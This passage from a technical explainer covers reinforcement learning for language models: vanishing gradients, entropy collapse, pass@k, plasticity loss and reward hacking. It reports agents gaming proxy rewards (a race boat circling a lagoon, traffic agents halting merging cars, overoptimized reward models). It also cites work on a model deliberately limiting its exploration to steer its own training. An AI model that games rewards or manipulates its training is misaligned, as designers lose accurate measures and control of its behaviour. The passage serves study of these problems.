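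A problem that the model solves 99.9% of the time also produces groups with zero advantage, though the model has little left to learn from it. DAPO filters out both kinds of group, a technique called *dynamic sampling*. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a report from the chip company NVIDIA, found that this speeds up training. Dynamic sampling makes better use of each batch, but it doesn't help the model learn to solve the hard problem, whose zero-advantage groups are discarded.

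Drawing more samples would not fully solve the problem, because the exact gradient is also tiny. Suppose the model chooses between a correct answer, with probability p, and a wrong one. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the preference for the correct answer is p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the reward. This slope is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.001.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this. For any prompt, the length of the gradient is at most

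constant × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

where the constant depends on the length of the answer and on how strongly the network's outputs respond to its weights. If a model's likely answers all earn nearly the same reward, the gradient almost vanishes, even when that reward is terrible. Optimizers that rescale the gradient of a whole batch don't help, because the prompt still contributes very little compared with the others. GRPO's division by the standard deviation partly compensates, but only in groups where the rewards differ.

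Supervised training on a correct answer instead increases log p, whose slope with respect to the same preference is 1 − p, or 0.999 for the hard problem. A few demonstrations can therefore get learning started. On some datasets, Razin and colleagues gave a model supervised training on only 1% of the inputs before reinforcement learning, and it reached 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. Raising the learning rate, sampling more randomly or adding an entropy bonus was not enough. These experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are very small by current standards, and only three of the seven datasets contained many inputs with this problem.

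The same argument applies to choosing a reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, a 2025 paper, proves that learning is slow whenever the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a model tends to produce, even if it ranks them correctly. A less accurate reward model that spreads its scores more widely can train the same model faster.

### Falling entropy

The agent learns from differences between samples, and reinforcement learning tends to make the samples more alike. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, for an entropy of 0.33. If the common answer is correct and training raises its probability to 0.95, entropy falls to 0.20, but if the rare answer is correct and its probability rises to 0.2, entropy rises to 0.50. Entropy therefore falls when the actions that earn more than average are mostly those the policy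 already favours.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that this was usually the case throughout training. According to a summary of the paper on Leon Ericsson's website, they trained eleven open models with three algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the run, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had already made 76% of their eventual gains. Cui and colleagues fitted the relation between performance R and entropy H with the formula

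R = −a eᴴ + b

where a and b are constants. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, for example, performance is 0.33 at H = 1, 0.44 at H = 0.5 and 0.50 at H = 0. The first half of the entropy buys a larger gain than the second, and once entropy is gone, performance can't rise above b − a.

The formula describes runs in which nobody tried to control entropy. Cui and colleagues also tested two methods that restrain the updates contributing most to its fall: Clip-Cov, which removes the gradient for some of the tokens responsible, and KL-Cov, which applies a KL penalty to them. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to using the methods, reports average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

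| Method | Model with 7 billion weights | Model with 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

When plain GRPO's entropy levelled off, KL-Cov's entropy was more than ten times higher. The ceiling b − a therefore depends on the training method, and a better method can exceed it.

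High entropy doesn't guarantee progress, however. Liu, Diao and colleagues raised entropy by tightening the lower clipping limit, which weakens the penalty on bad actions, but learning didn't improve. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical notes on training language models, describes a run whose entropy stayed high while its accuracy fluctuated, and others in which low entropy accompanied useful specialization. It recommends reading entropy together with scores on held-out problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also finds the evidence conflicting and leaves open whether entropy directly affects performance. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) does link more severe entropy collapse to another problem, worse *calibration* (the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right).

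### New abilities or more frequent ones?

If a model can learn only from answers it already produces, reinforcement learning might make its existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Researchers usually test this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over many problems. For a problem that the model solves with probability 0.001, pass@1 is 0.1% and pass@256 is about 23%. To estimate it, they draw n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and calculate

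pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose it raises the chance of solving one problem from 0.2 to 0.9 but lowers the chance of solving another from 0.02 to 0.0001. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to about 51%.

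Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared open models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on *verifiable rewards*, which come from an automatic check such as comparing the final answer with a known solution. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models typically caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 competition problems, using GRPO with eight answers per problem, and tested it on 821 others:

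| Updates | Training pass@1 | Training pass@256 | Test pass@1 | Test pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The losses at pass@256 were much smaller than the gains at pass@1. The Reinforce++ algorithm slightly improved pass@256 on both sets of problems, and GRPO briefly raised it on an easier benchmark, but none of the six algorithms tested improved it substantially.

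A model with 256 attempts might guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school problems, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 questions and the trained model for 23 of 25. Results were similar in programming, where guessing is also unlikely to work because the code has to pass every test. Falling entropy explained only part of the effect. When they made the trained model sample more randomly, to match the original model's entropy, it improved slightly but still fell behind the original at large k.

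However, Cai and colleagues cite some evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can expand the range of problems a model can solve. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes one method for training longer, ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning). Ordinary training with a fixed reference model stalls after a few hundred updates, because the KL penalty grows until it dominates the objective. To prevent this, ProRL periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model and restarts the optimizer.

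Liu, Diao and colleagues used the same resets when they trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 16,000 GPU-hours. Its scores improved by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The comparison doesn't include pass@k at large k, so we can't tell whether the model gained new abilities or used old ones more reliably. Some of the puzzle gain also came from formatting, since the original model often put its answers in the wrong tags. In several harder puzzle categories, the model often made no meaningful progress, which the researchers attributed to missing skills or background knowledge.

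The theory of Huang and colleagues suggests why resets might help. A strong penalty for moving away from a recent policy keeps each stage of training close to where it started, so the best answers don't become too rare. Because the reference policy is updated between stages, the policy can still change a lot over many stages. They proved that, for several algorithms of this kind, the number of samples and updates needed depends on how often the base model finds the best answers. The proofs assume that training adjusts only a final layer on top of fixed features.

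In 2026, Cai and colleagues expanded models' abilities more clearly, but with help from a teacher model. They sampled 256 answers to each problem to find the problems at the edge of a model's ability, then used the teacher to write worked solutions for 20 of them. After supervised training on these solutions, they ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and they repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, average pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the original models, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher supplied reasoning that the models had not found themselves, so the result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that imitating a stronger model can add abilities where reinforcement learning doesn't.

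Part of the dispute is about what counts as an ability. A softmax policy gives every possible answer some probability, so the original model would solve any problem given enough samples. An ability is therefore "new" only relative to a limit on attempts, such as 256. Within such limits, Yue and colleagues make a good case that short training runs mainly concentrate probability on solutions the model could already find. But their models had at most 32 billion weights, and agents that learned Go or Atari from scratch clearly acquired strategies they lacked at the start. Yue and colleagues suggest that language differs from these games because it has far more possible actions, and because most text unlike the base model's usual output is nonsense and gets no reward.

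### Widening the search

*Exploration bonuses* add a reward for trying something unfamiliar. A common bonus for reaching state s is β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits so far. With β = 0.1, the bonus is 0.1 on the first visit and 0.01 on the hundredth. In the task with 20 rooms, such a bonus rewards the robot for reaching each new room, so it can learn the doors one at a time. The method relies on unfamiliar states being worth visiting. A screen of random static would keep producing unfamiliar images, and the bonus could hold a robot in front of it indefinitely.

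*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) gives language models an exploration bonus by adding a capped entropy term to the advantage. It reports that entropy tends to be high at words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "because" and "however", and where a model checks its own work. The method assumes that uncertainty marks a useful place to explore, but a model may also be uncertain because it is confused.

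A *curriculum* orders the tasks so that the agent succeeds often enough to learn at every stage. It requires a way to measure difficulty, and it helps only if skills learned on easier tasks carry over to harder ones. The right difficulty also changes as the agent improves, so Cai and colleagues measured it again in each round. When most problems were too hard for the model, they mixed in easier ones, because the hard ones alone would have produced mostly groups with zero advantage.

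Designers can also change where the model starts in a problem. Suppose a solution has three steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.1, so it solves the whole problem with probability 0.001. If training starts with the first two steps already done correctly, the chance of success is 0.1, and a group of 16 answers contains at least one success about 81% of the time. Once the model gets the last step right 90% of the time, training can start one step earlier, where the chance of success is 0.09. Once the model gets both later steps right 90% of the time, training can start from the beginning, where the chance of success is 0.081 and about 74% of groups contain at least one success.

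This method needs a partial solution to start from and an environment that can be reset to a chosen state. Both are easy to arrange for a mathematics problem with a known solution, but harder for a robot in a busy warehouse. For a problem that nobody has solved, there is no partial solution to start from unless the agent has already got part of the way.

All of these methods treat the gaps in what an agent tries as accidental. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that a capable model could deliberately limit what it tries during training to influence the result.

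Finding a better action is of little use if the network can no longer learn from it, and an agent can lose this ability at the same time as it explores less. When PPO controls a robot arm, it typically draws each movement from a bell curve around the network's preferred value. The agent explores less as this curve narrows, and *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) links the narrowing to a decline in the network's ability to learn new tasks.

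## Networks that lose the ability to learn

Long training can leave a network less able to learn than it was at the start. One can test for this by training the network and a *freshly initialized* one, which has the same design but random weights, on the same new data for the same number of updates. If the older network does worse, it has lost *plasticity*. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) uses essentially this definition.

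Losing plasticity is different from forgetting. A robot that has forgotten how to reach a dock on the right still has its plasticity if it relearns this as quickly as a new robot would learn it. Losing plasticity is also different from being stuck. If a policy is stuck because it never tries the best action, a fresh network trained on the same moves would have no evidence for that action either.

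The last distinction is hard to draw in practice because an agent that learns badly also collects bad data. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by testing the network on an artificial task. They add random offsets to the network's current outputs, train it to match the shifted outputs, and measure the fraction of the initial error it removes in a fixed number of steps. For example, if the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8.

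### Early evidence

Reinforcement learning resembles a long series of tasks even when the environment never changes. As the policy improves, the agent visits different states, so its training data change. With bootstrapping, the targets change too. For example, the target for moving right from cell 2 rose from 0.72 to 0.81.

Nikishin and colleagues named one form of the problem in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). An agent with *primacy bias* fits its earliest experience too closely, which hinders later learning. To remedy this, they periodically reinitialized the last few layers of the network but kept the store of past moves. The new layers then learn from everything in the store, including moves by policies much better than the first one. When a reset helps, it suggests that the old weights were holding the agent back and that the stored data were good enough.

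Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, began with supervised learning, where a network's mistakes can't affect its training data. They trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs, such as cats and houses, and the tasks did not get harder. Accuracy was as high as 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it was close to or below that of a simple linear model, whatever the step size.

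In a second experiment, they added image classes five at a time until there were 100, and compared the network at each stage with one trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training helped at first but hurt accuracy after 40 classes, and at 100 classes the older network's accuracy was 5% lower.

They then used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. When the friction stayed constant, average reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. The changes that the agent itself caused in its data and targets were evidently enough to cause the collapse.

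### What changes inside the network

One suspected cause is the *dormant unit*. Many networks are built from units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If an update pushes a unit's input below zero for every example, its output and the gradient for its incoming weights are always zero, so gradient descent on those examples can't reactivate it directly. In the ant experiment, most of the network's units became dormant.

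Growing weights can have a similar effect. In a network with normalized layers, doubling all the weights may leave the outputs unchanged. The gradient is then half as large, and an update must be twice as large to change the weights by the same proportion, so the *effective learning rate* falls to a quarter. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, note that it only halves for optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient. They restore the weights to their original size and periodically raise the learning rate. The increase has to be temporary because fine adjustments need small steps.

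A network's features can also lose *rank*, a measure of how many independent patterns they contain. Suppose a network has two features for the three corridor cells, with values 1, 2, 3 and 2, 4, 6. The second is twice the first, so the last layer can only produce estimates proportional to the cell's number. It can't represent the true values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

Finally, the *curvature* of the objective, which is how quickly its slope changes, may increase. Gradient steps tend to become unstable when the step size exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature, so a step size that worked early in training may later overshoot.

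Each of these changes often accompanies plasticity loss, but none does so reliably. Maheshwari and colleagues cite earlier work by Lyle and others that constructed counterexamples for every proposed indicator. The evidence from language models is also mixed. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) found a layer with more than 95% dormant units in one model. In the model that lost the most plasticity, however, the share of dormant units stopped rising while learning kept getting worse. In a third model, the average weight shrank during part of the decline. Plasticity loss may well have several causes, and the main one may differ between networks.

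### Why PPO can collapse

PPO's clipping depends on the network treating states somewhat independently. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla et al., 2024) connected the collapse of PPO's features with a failure of clipping. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) cites that paper for the point that drastic changes in a model's confidence undermine clipping.

Suppose only one feature is left, with a value of 1 in state A and 3 in state B. An update that raises the preference for a rare action by 0.1 in A raises it by 0.3 in B. The action's probability grows by a factor of about 1.1 in A, within the usual limit of 1.2, but by about 1.35 in B. Clipping removes the gradient from B, but the updates for A keep pushing the policy in B further. Dohare and colleagues also saw the rank of PPO's features fall sharply in the ant experiment, although the drop alone doesn't show which failure came first.

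Grieco and colleagues trace the collapse to the spread, σ, of the bell curve from which PPO samples actions. The log-probability of an action a is −(a − μ)²/(2σ²), where μ is the centre of the curve, plus a term that doesn't depend on μ. Its slope with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ². A typical action lies about σ from the centre, so the slope is about 1/σ in size, and the curvature is 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, gradients become about ten times larger and the curvature a hundred times larger.

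In a simulated robot arm, they reset σ every 500 rounds of training, and the gradients and curvature followed these relationships closely. They then repeated the ant experiment with 100 runs per method. Standard PPO collapsed again, but when they forced σ to follow the values it took in runs with a penalty on large weights, PPO did as well as in those runs. Shrinking the step size in proportion to σ² also prevented the collapse, but reward levelled off slightly above 2,000, while the better methods reached about 4,000. Overly large steps therefore explain the collapse, but not all of the agent's difficulty in adapting.

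Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ fully explains why several remedies work. The result is strong for the ant because they changed σ directly instead of only observing it. But σ can't explain plasticity loss in general, since Dohare's image classifiers had no policy and no σ.

Restoring the spread also helped when the task changed. After one joint of the simulated arm was locked, a policy retrained with a single reset of σ solved the new task within 100 rounds. Stronger entropy bonuses, which also widen the spread, helped too. One policy per method was then tested on a real arm with 50 targets, and the one trained with the reset scored highest.

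### What resets restore and what they cost

Reinitializing a whole network removes dormant units, oversized weights and collapsed features together, so it can work even when no one knows which of them is causing the problem. But it also erases what the network has learned. The agent has to relearn from stored experience, and until it does, an almost untrained policy is in control, which could be dangerous for a real robot. PPO normally doesn't store past experience for reuse, so a full reset would set it back even further.

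Maheshwari and colleagues lessen this problem with AltNet, a method that uses two networks. One acts while the other learns from the shared store of moves. At regular intervals, AltNet resets the active network and hands control to the other, so a reset network always trains before it acts. They compared AltNet with other reset methods on four simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each. All the agents used *Soft Actor-Critic* (SAC), an actor-critic method that learns from stored moves and rewards entropy. The scores below measure the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent learns quickly and performs steadily.

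| Method | 1 update per step | 4 updates per step |
|---|---|---|
| SAC without resets | 430 | 409 |
| SAC with full resets | 467 | 565 |
| Several networks, reset in turn | 510 | 585 |
| AltNet | 543 | 617 |

Resets helped more when the agent made more updates per step. With one update per step, agents with full resets scored below plain SAC on two of the four tasks. AltNet did nearly as well with two smaller networks whose total size matched one SAC network, so its advantage doesn't come from having more weights. But the waiting network learns entirely from another policy's actions, which is the off-policy part of the deadly triad.

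*L2 regularization*, a penalty on large weights, avoids sudden drops in performance. It kept Dohare's image classifiers improving for at least 5,000 tasks and largely prevented PPO's collapse. But in the ant task, it made the network's weights so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour. Maheshwari and colleagues add that pulling weights towards zero can make the loss of rank worse.

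Dohare and colleagues developed *continual backpropagation*, which reinitializes a tiny proportion of little-used units at every step. In the experiment with 100 image classes, it eliminated the loss of plasticity. On the ant task, it worked best with a slight L2 penalty and was very sensitive to its settings without one.

Continual backpropagation's advantage on the ant task is now in doubt. Dohare and colleagues compared policies that drew their movements at random. When Grieco and colleagues removed the randomness from the final policies, continual backpropagation earned about 20% less reward than L2 alone. The second comparison may matter more in practice, since engineers often remove this randomness before using a robot.

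### When unstable values are the larger problem

Bordne and Biedenkapp tested SAC on three simulated robots: a four-legged runner, a walking humanoid and a two-legged runner. They added random noise to what the agents observed or to the actions they took, and compared plain SAC to versions with resets every 200,000 steps, with layer normalization, and with both. They ran each setting five times.

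The remedies helped on the quadruped and the humanoid but not on the easier walker. The overall advantage of resets grew as the observations became noisier, but at the highest noise level all four versions did about equally badly on the humanoid. On the walker, noise left the networks more plastic on average, perhaps because it kept them from settling too early on simple behaviour.

Combining resets with layer normalization did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise. With resets alone, the loss of plasticity after each reset eventually became negligible, but with the combination it continued. The combination did better than resets alone when the noise was in the actions, so these results aren't a reason to avoid it in general.

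The worst failure occurred on the quadruped with very noisy observations, and its immediate cause was different. Plain SAC's value estimates grew far beyond plausible levels, and training never recovered. This is the instability of temporal-difference learning described earlier, and fitting such huge targets can also damage plasticity. Layer normalization helped mainly by preventing this divergence, and the network still lost some plasticity. Resets helped with both problems. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that in noisy environments, keeping value estimates stable matters more for SAC than preventing it from overfitting early data. They cite a 2024 study in which Hussing and colleagues attribute primacy bias itself to diverging values.

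### Giving recent moves more weight

Old data can also slow learning by diluting new data. Suppose a network has fitted its first k − 1 episodes perfectly, so the gradient on them is zero. If the agent adds one more episode and samples all k equally, the new gradient is 1/k of what the latest episode alone would give, or 0.1% when k is 1,000.

In *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) counter this with *sample weight decay*, which makes the agent sample old moves less often. If an episode's weight falls by 0.01 for each later episode, down to a minimum of 0.1, the newest of 1,000 episodes has about 0.7% of the total weight. The method raised aggregate scores by 13.7% to 30.1% across several algorithms and sets of tasks. Giving older moves more weight did worse than sampling evenly, which supports the idea that recency matters.

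The theory is less complete than the experiments. The gradient also contains a term for shifting targets, which vanishes only at the last step of an episode. A fresh network that sampled evenly from the same store of past moves would train on the newest moves just as rarely, so part of the problem comes from the data mix, not the network. The method takes little computation and erases nothing, but it needs such a store, so it doesn't apply directly to PPO.

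### Evidence from language models

There is little evidence from language models. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, to predict text in eight languages. They cycled through the languages, training on 5 billion tokens of one before moving to the next. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its errors fell.

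All the models eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly, and smaller ones declined sooner. The two smallest got worse right after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million weights did so only after the seventh. The time before the decline began grew roughly with the number of weights to the power 0.83, so doubling a model's size made that time about 1.8 times as long. Three of the smaller models also declined when all eight languages were mixed from the start, so the decline doesn't require abrupt changes of task.

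These effects were fairly small, and each model was compared with itself after its first cycle, not with a fresh network. A model could decline by this measure and still learn Vietnamese faster than one that had never seen any language. If the trend is extrapolated, the decline would begin at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights. This agrees with a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues, which found that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens. The study found no consistent decline in models with 7 billion weights.

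None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *When RL Fails after SFT*. They gave a model with 4 billion weights supervised training on mathematics, passing through the data either 2 or 32 times, and then applied reinforcement learning. The longer supervised training slightly raised the initial score on a mathematics test, from 15.2% to 15.8%, but cut the model's entropy from 0.184 to 0.024. Reinforcement learning then improved the model trained for longer much less, and changed its weights less even though its gradients were larger.

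Liu and colleagues interpret this as lost plasticity. But such low entropy also limits exploration, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network had become less plastic or merely explored too little. Because a full reset would erase language skills the model needs, Liu and colleagues instead average its weights with those of the original model and return the neurons most responsible for its overconfidence to their original values. They report that reinforcement learning then works better in mathematics and in tasks where the model acts as an agent.

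## When the reward measures the wrong thing

Better exploration, steadier value estimates and well-timed resets all help an agent earn more reward. When the reward measures the wrong thing, they also help it do more of what its designers didn't want.

OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race around a course. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress towards the finish. According to *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

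Every update in such a run can be correct for the reward the agent is given. Suppose that finishing the course earns 20 points and circling for the same length of time earns 30. An agent that circles in a fraction p of its attempts has an expected score of 20 + 10p. At p = 0.1 this is 21, so the advantage is +9 for circling and −1 for racing. The policy gradient therefore makes circling more likely, which is correct for this reward. By the time p reaches 0.9, the average score has risen to 29, but the boat finishes only one race in ten. An agent that explored too little to find the lagoon would have kept finishing races.

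Designers often add intermediate rewards because a single reward at the end is hard to find. DeepMind (2020) notes that these can change the best policy unless they are *potential-based*. A potential-based bonus assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the discounted sum of bonuses over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel. If Φ is zero at the end, only −Φ(start) remains, which is the same for every route. With γ = 1, the bonuses for a full circle in the lagoon would sum to zero.

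### When can one reward replace another?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of the problem. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under the *true reward*, which expresses what the designers want, and J₂ its expected return under the *proxy*, the reward used in training. The two rewards are *hackable* for a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

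J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π′ to π then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which earns more true reward. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. The kitchen changes the true reward by at most 1, which can't outweigh a difference of at least 1 in the reward from the other two rooms.

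But the same proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic with probability 0.6 and nothing else | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Clean the attic with probability 0.5 and always clean the kitchen | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Switching from the second policy to the first gains 0.1 on the proxy and loses 0.9 of true reward.

Two rewards are unhackable if no change of policy raises the return under one while lowering it under the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, this holds over all stochastic policies only if one reward gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies in the same order.

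The proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum, J = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a), where F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. We can picture each reward as an arrow in the space of these visit counts, pointing in the direction in which its return rises fastest. We scale the arrows for the true reward and the proxy to length 1 and call them r₁ and r₂. A move along r₂ − r₁ raises the proxy return by 1 − r₁·r₂ and lowers the true return by the same amount. This amount is 0.5 if the arrows are 60 degrees apart and only 0.015 if they are 10 degrees apart, but the proxy is hackable in both cases. Stochastic policies can shift the visit counts slightly in any direction the environment allows, so there is always a pair of policies for which switching from one to the other raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, unless the arrows coincide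 or one of the rewards gives every policy the same return.

### What fewer policies would change

Skalse and colleagues showed that this result still holds if we consider only policies that do well on the proxy, as a trained policy should, however close to optimal they must be. It also holds if we consider only policies that are nearly deterministic. Both sets still contain a small region in which all the probabilities can vary freely, which is all the proof requires.

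If the set of policies is finite, however, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that neither treats all policies alike nor ranks them exactly as the true reward does. The set of all deterministic policies is finite, which is why the cleaning robot could safely ignore the kitchen.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later confirmed the result for stochastic policies as a special case of a more general theory, but found that the result for finite sets holds only if the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. If policy C's visit counts are halfway between those of A and B, its value is halfway between theirs under every reward. A proxy must then rank the three policies exactly as the true reward does, or in reverse, or all equal. The paper also shows that when agents plan with a learned model of their environment, errors in the model can reverse the ranking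 of policies just as errors in the reward can. For these agents, even a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee a safe substitute.

These results are of limited use to a designer. The theorem for finite sets guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but not that the designer's own proxy is safe, and the attic-only proxy is hackable even without randomness. Deep networks output continuous probabilities, so their policies don't form a finite set. But a network with far fewer weights than states can't vary every probability freely, so the theorem for stochastic policies may not apply either. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of infinite sets without a freely varying region, and only one of them allows unhackable pairs.

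The definition is also very strict. A dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change, earning little proxy reward and much true reward. That possibility is enough to make its reward hackable, although training would almost certainly never find such a policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and proposes one based on the correlation between proxy and true reward. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked. The harm a proxy does depends on how far training pushes the policy.

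### The rise and fall of true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this harm in language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been very expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the labels to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy with PPO.

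The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimization*. For reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed

R = d (a − b ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The starting policy has a score of 0. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the formula gives:

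| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

The slope of R is a − b − b ln d, so R peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), or about 2.7 here. True reward falls back to zero at d = e^(a/b), or about 7.4, where all the gains from training are gone. Someone who saw only the proxy score would notice nothing wrong at either point.

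Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes, the first of which is noise in the proxy. If the noise is independent of quality and varies as much as quality does, under simple assumptions each extra point of proxy score adds only half a point of true reward. Such noise slows improvement but can't reverse it. They attribute the decline mainly to the second cause, answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps.

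Using a larger reward model reduced b but barely changed a. Lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example moves the peak from 2.7 to 4.5 and raises the true reward there from 1.36 to 1.79. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula had about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of answers didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of preference data, and develops a theory that treats data and distance from the starting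 policy as separate budgets.

All of these experiments measure true reward with a substitute. Gao and colleagues treat the gold model's scores as correct by definition, even when they are wrong, so their experiment leaves out any gap between what people approve of and what they want.

### Sudden changes in more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that true reward can also fall abruptly, which gives designers less warning than a smooth decline. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They then trained policies with networks of different sizes on these rewards. With five of the nine, larger networks earned less true reward, and in four of those cases behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network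 size.

In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy reward measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption, but larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road. Suppose ten cars all travel at 20 metres per second when one of them merges. If that car stops instead and the other nine speed up to 25, the average rises to 22.5, although one car never arrives.

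The effect of larger networks seemed to depend on what was wrong with the proxy. As networks grew, true reward fell for only one of the four proxies that measured the right things but gave them the wrong weights. It fell for three of the four that used a different measure, such as speed in place of journey time. These are small numbers, and a larger network is only one way to make an agent more capable. With one wrongly weighted Atari proxy, true reward did not fall as networks grew, but it did fall when training went on for longer.

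Most of the proxies correlated strongly with the true reward, so correlation alone is weak protection against hacking. But greater capability doesn't always bring more hacking. When Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion weights, true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy for both, and the gap between proxy and true reward was about the same. They tried only two sizes, and their models could already write reasonable answers at the start, whereas Pan and colleagues' agents started from scratch.

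### Language models and their tests

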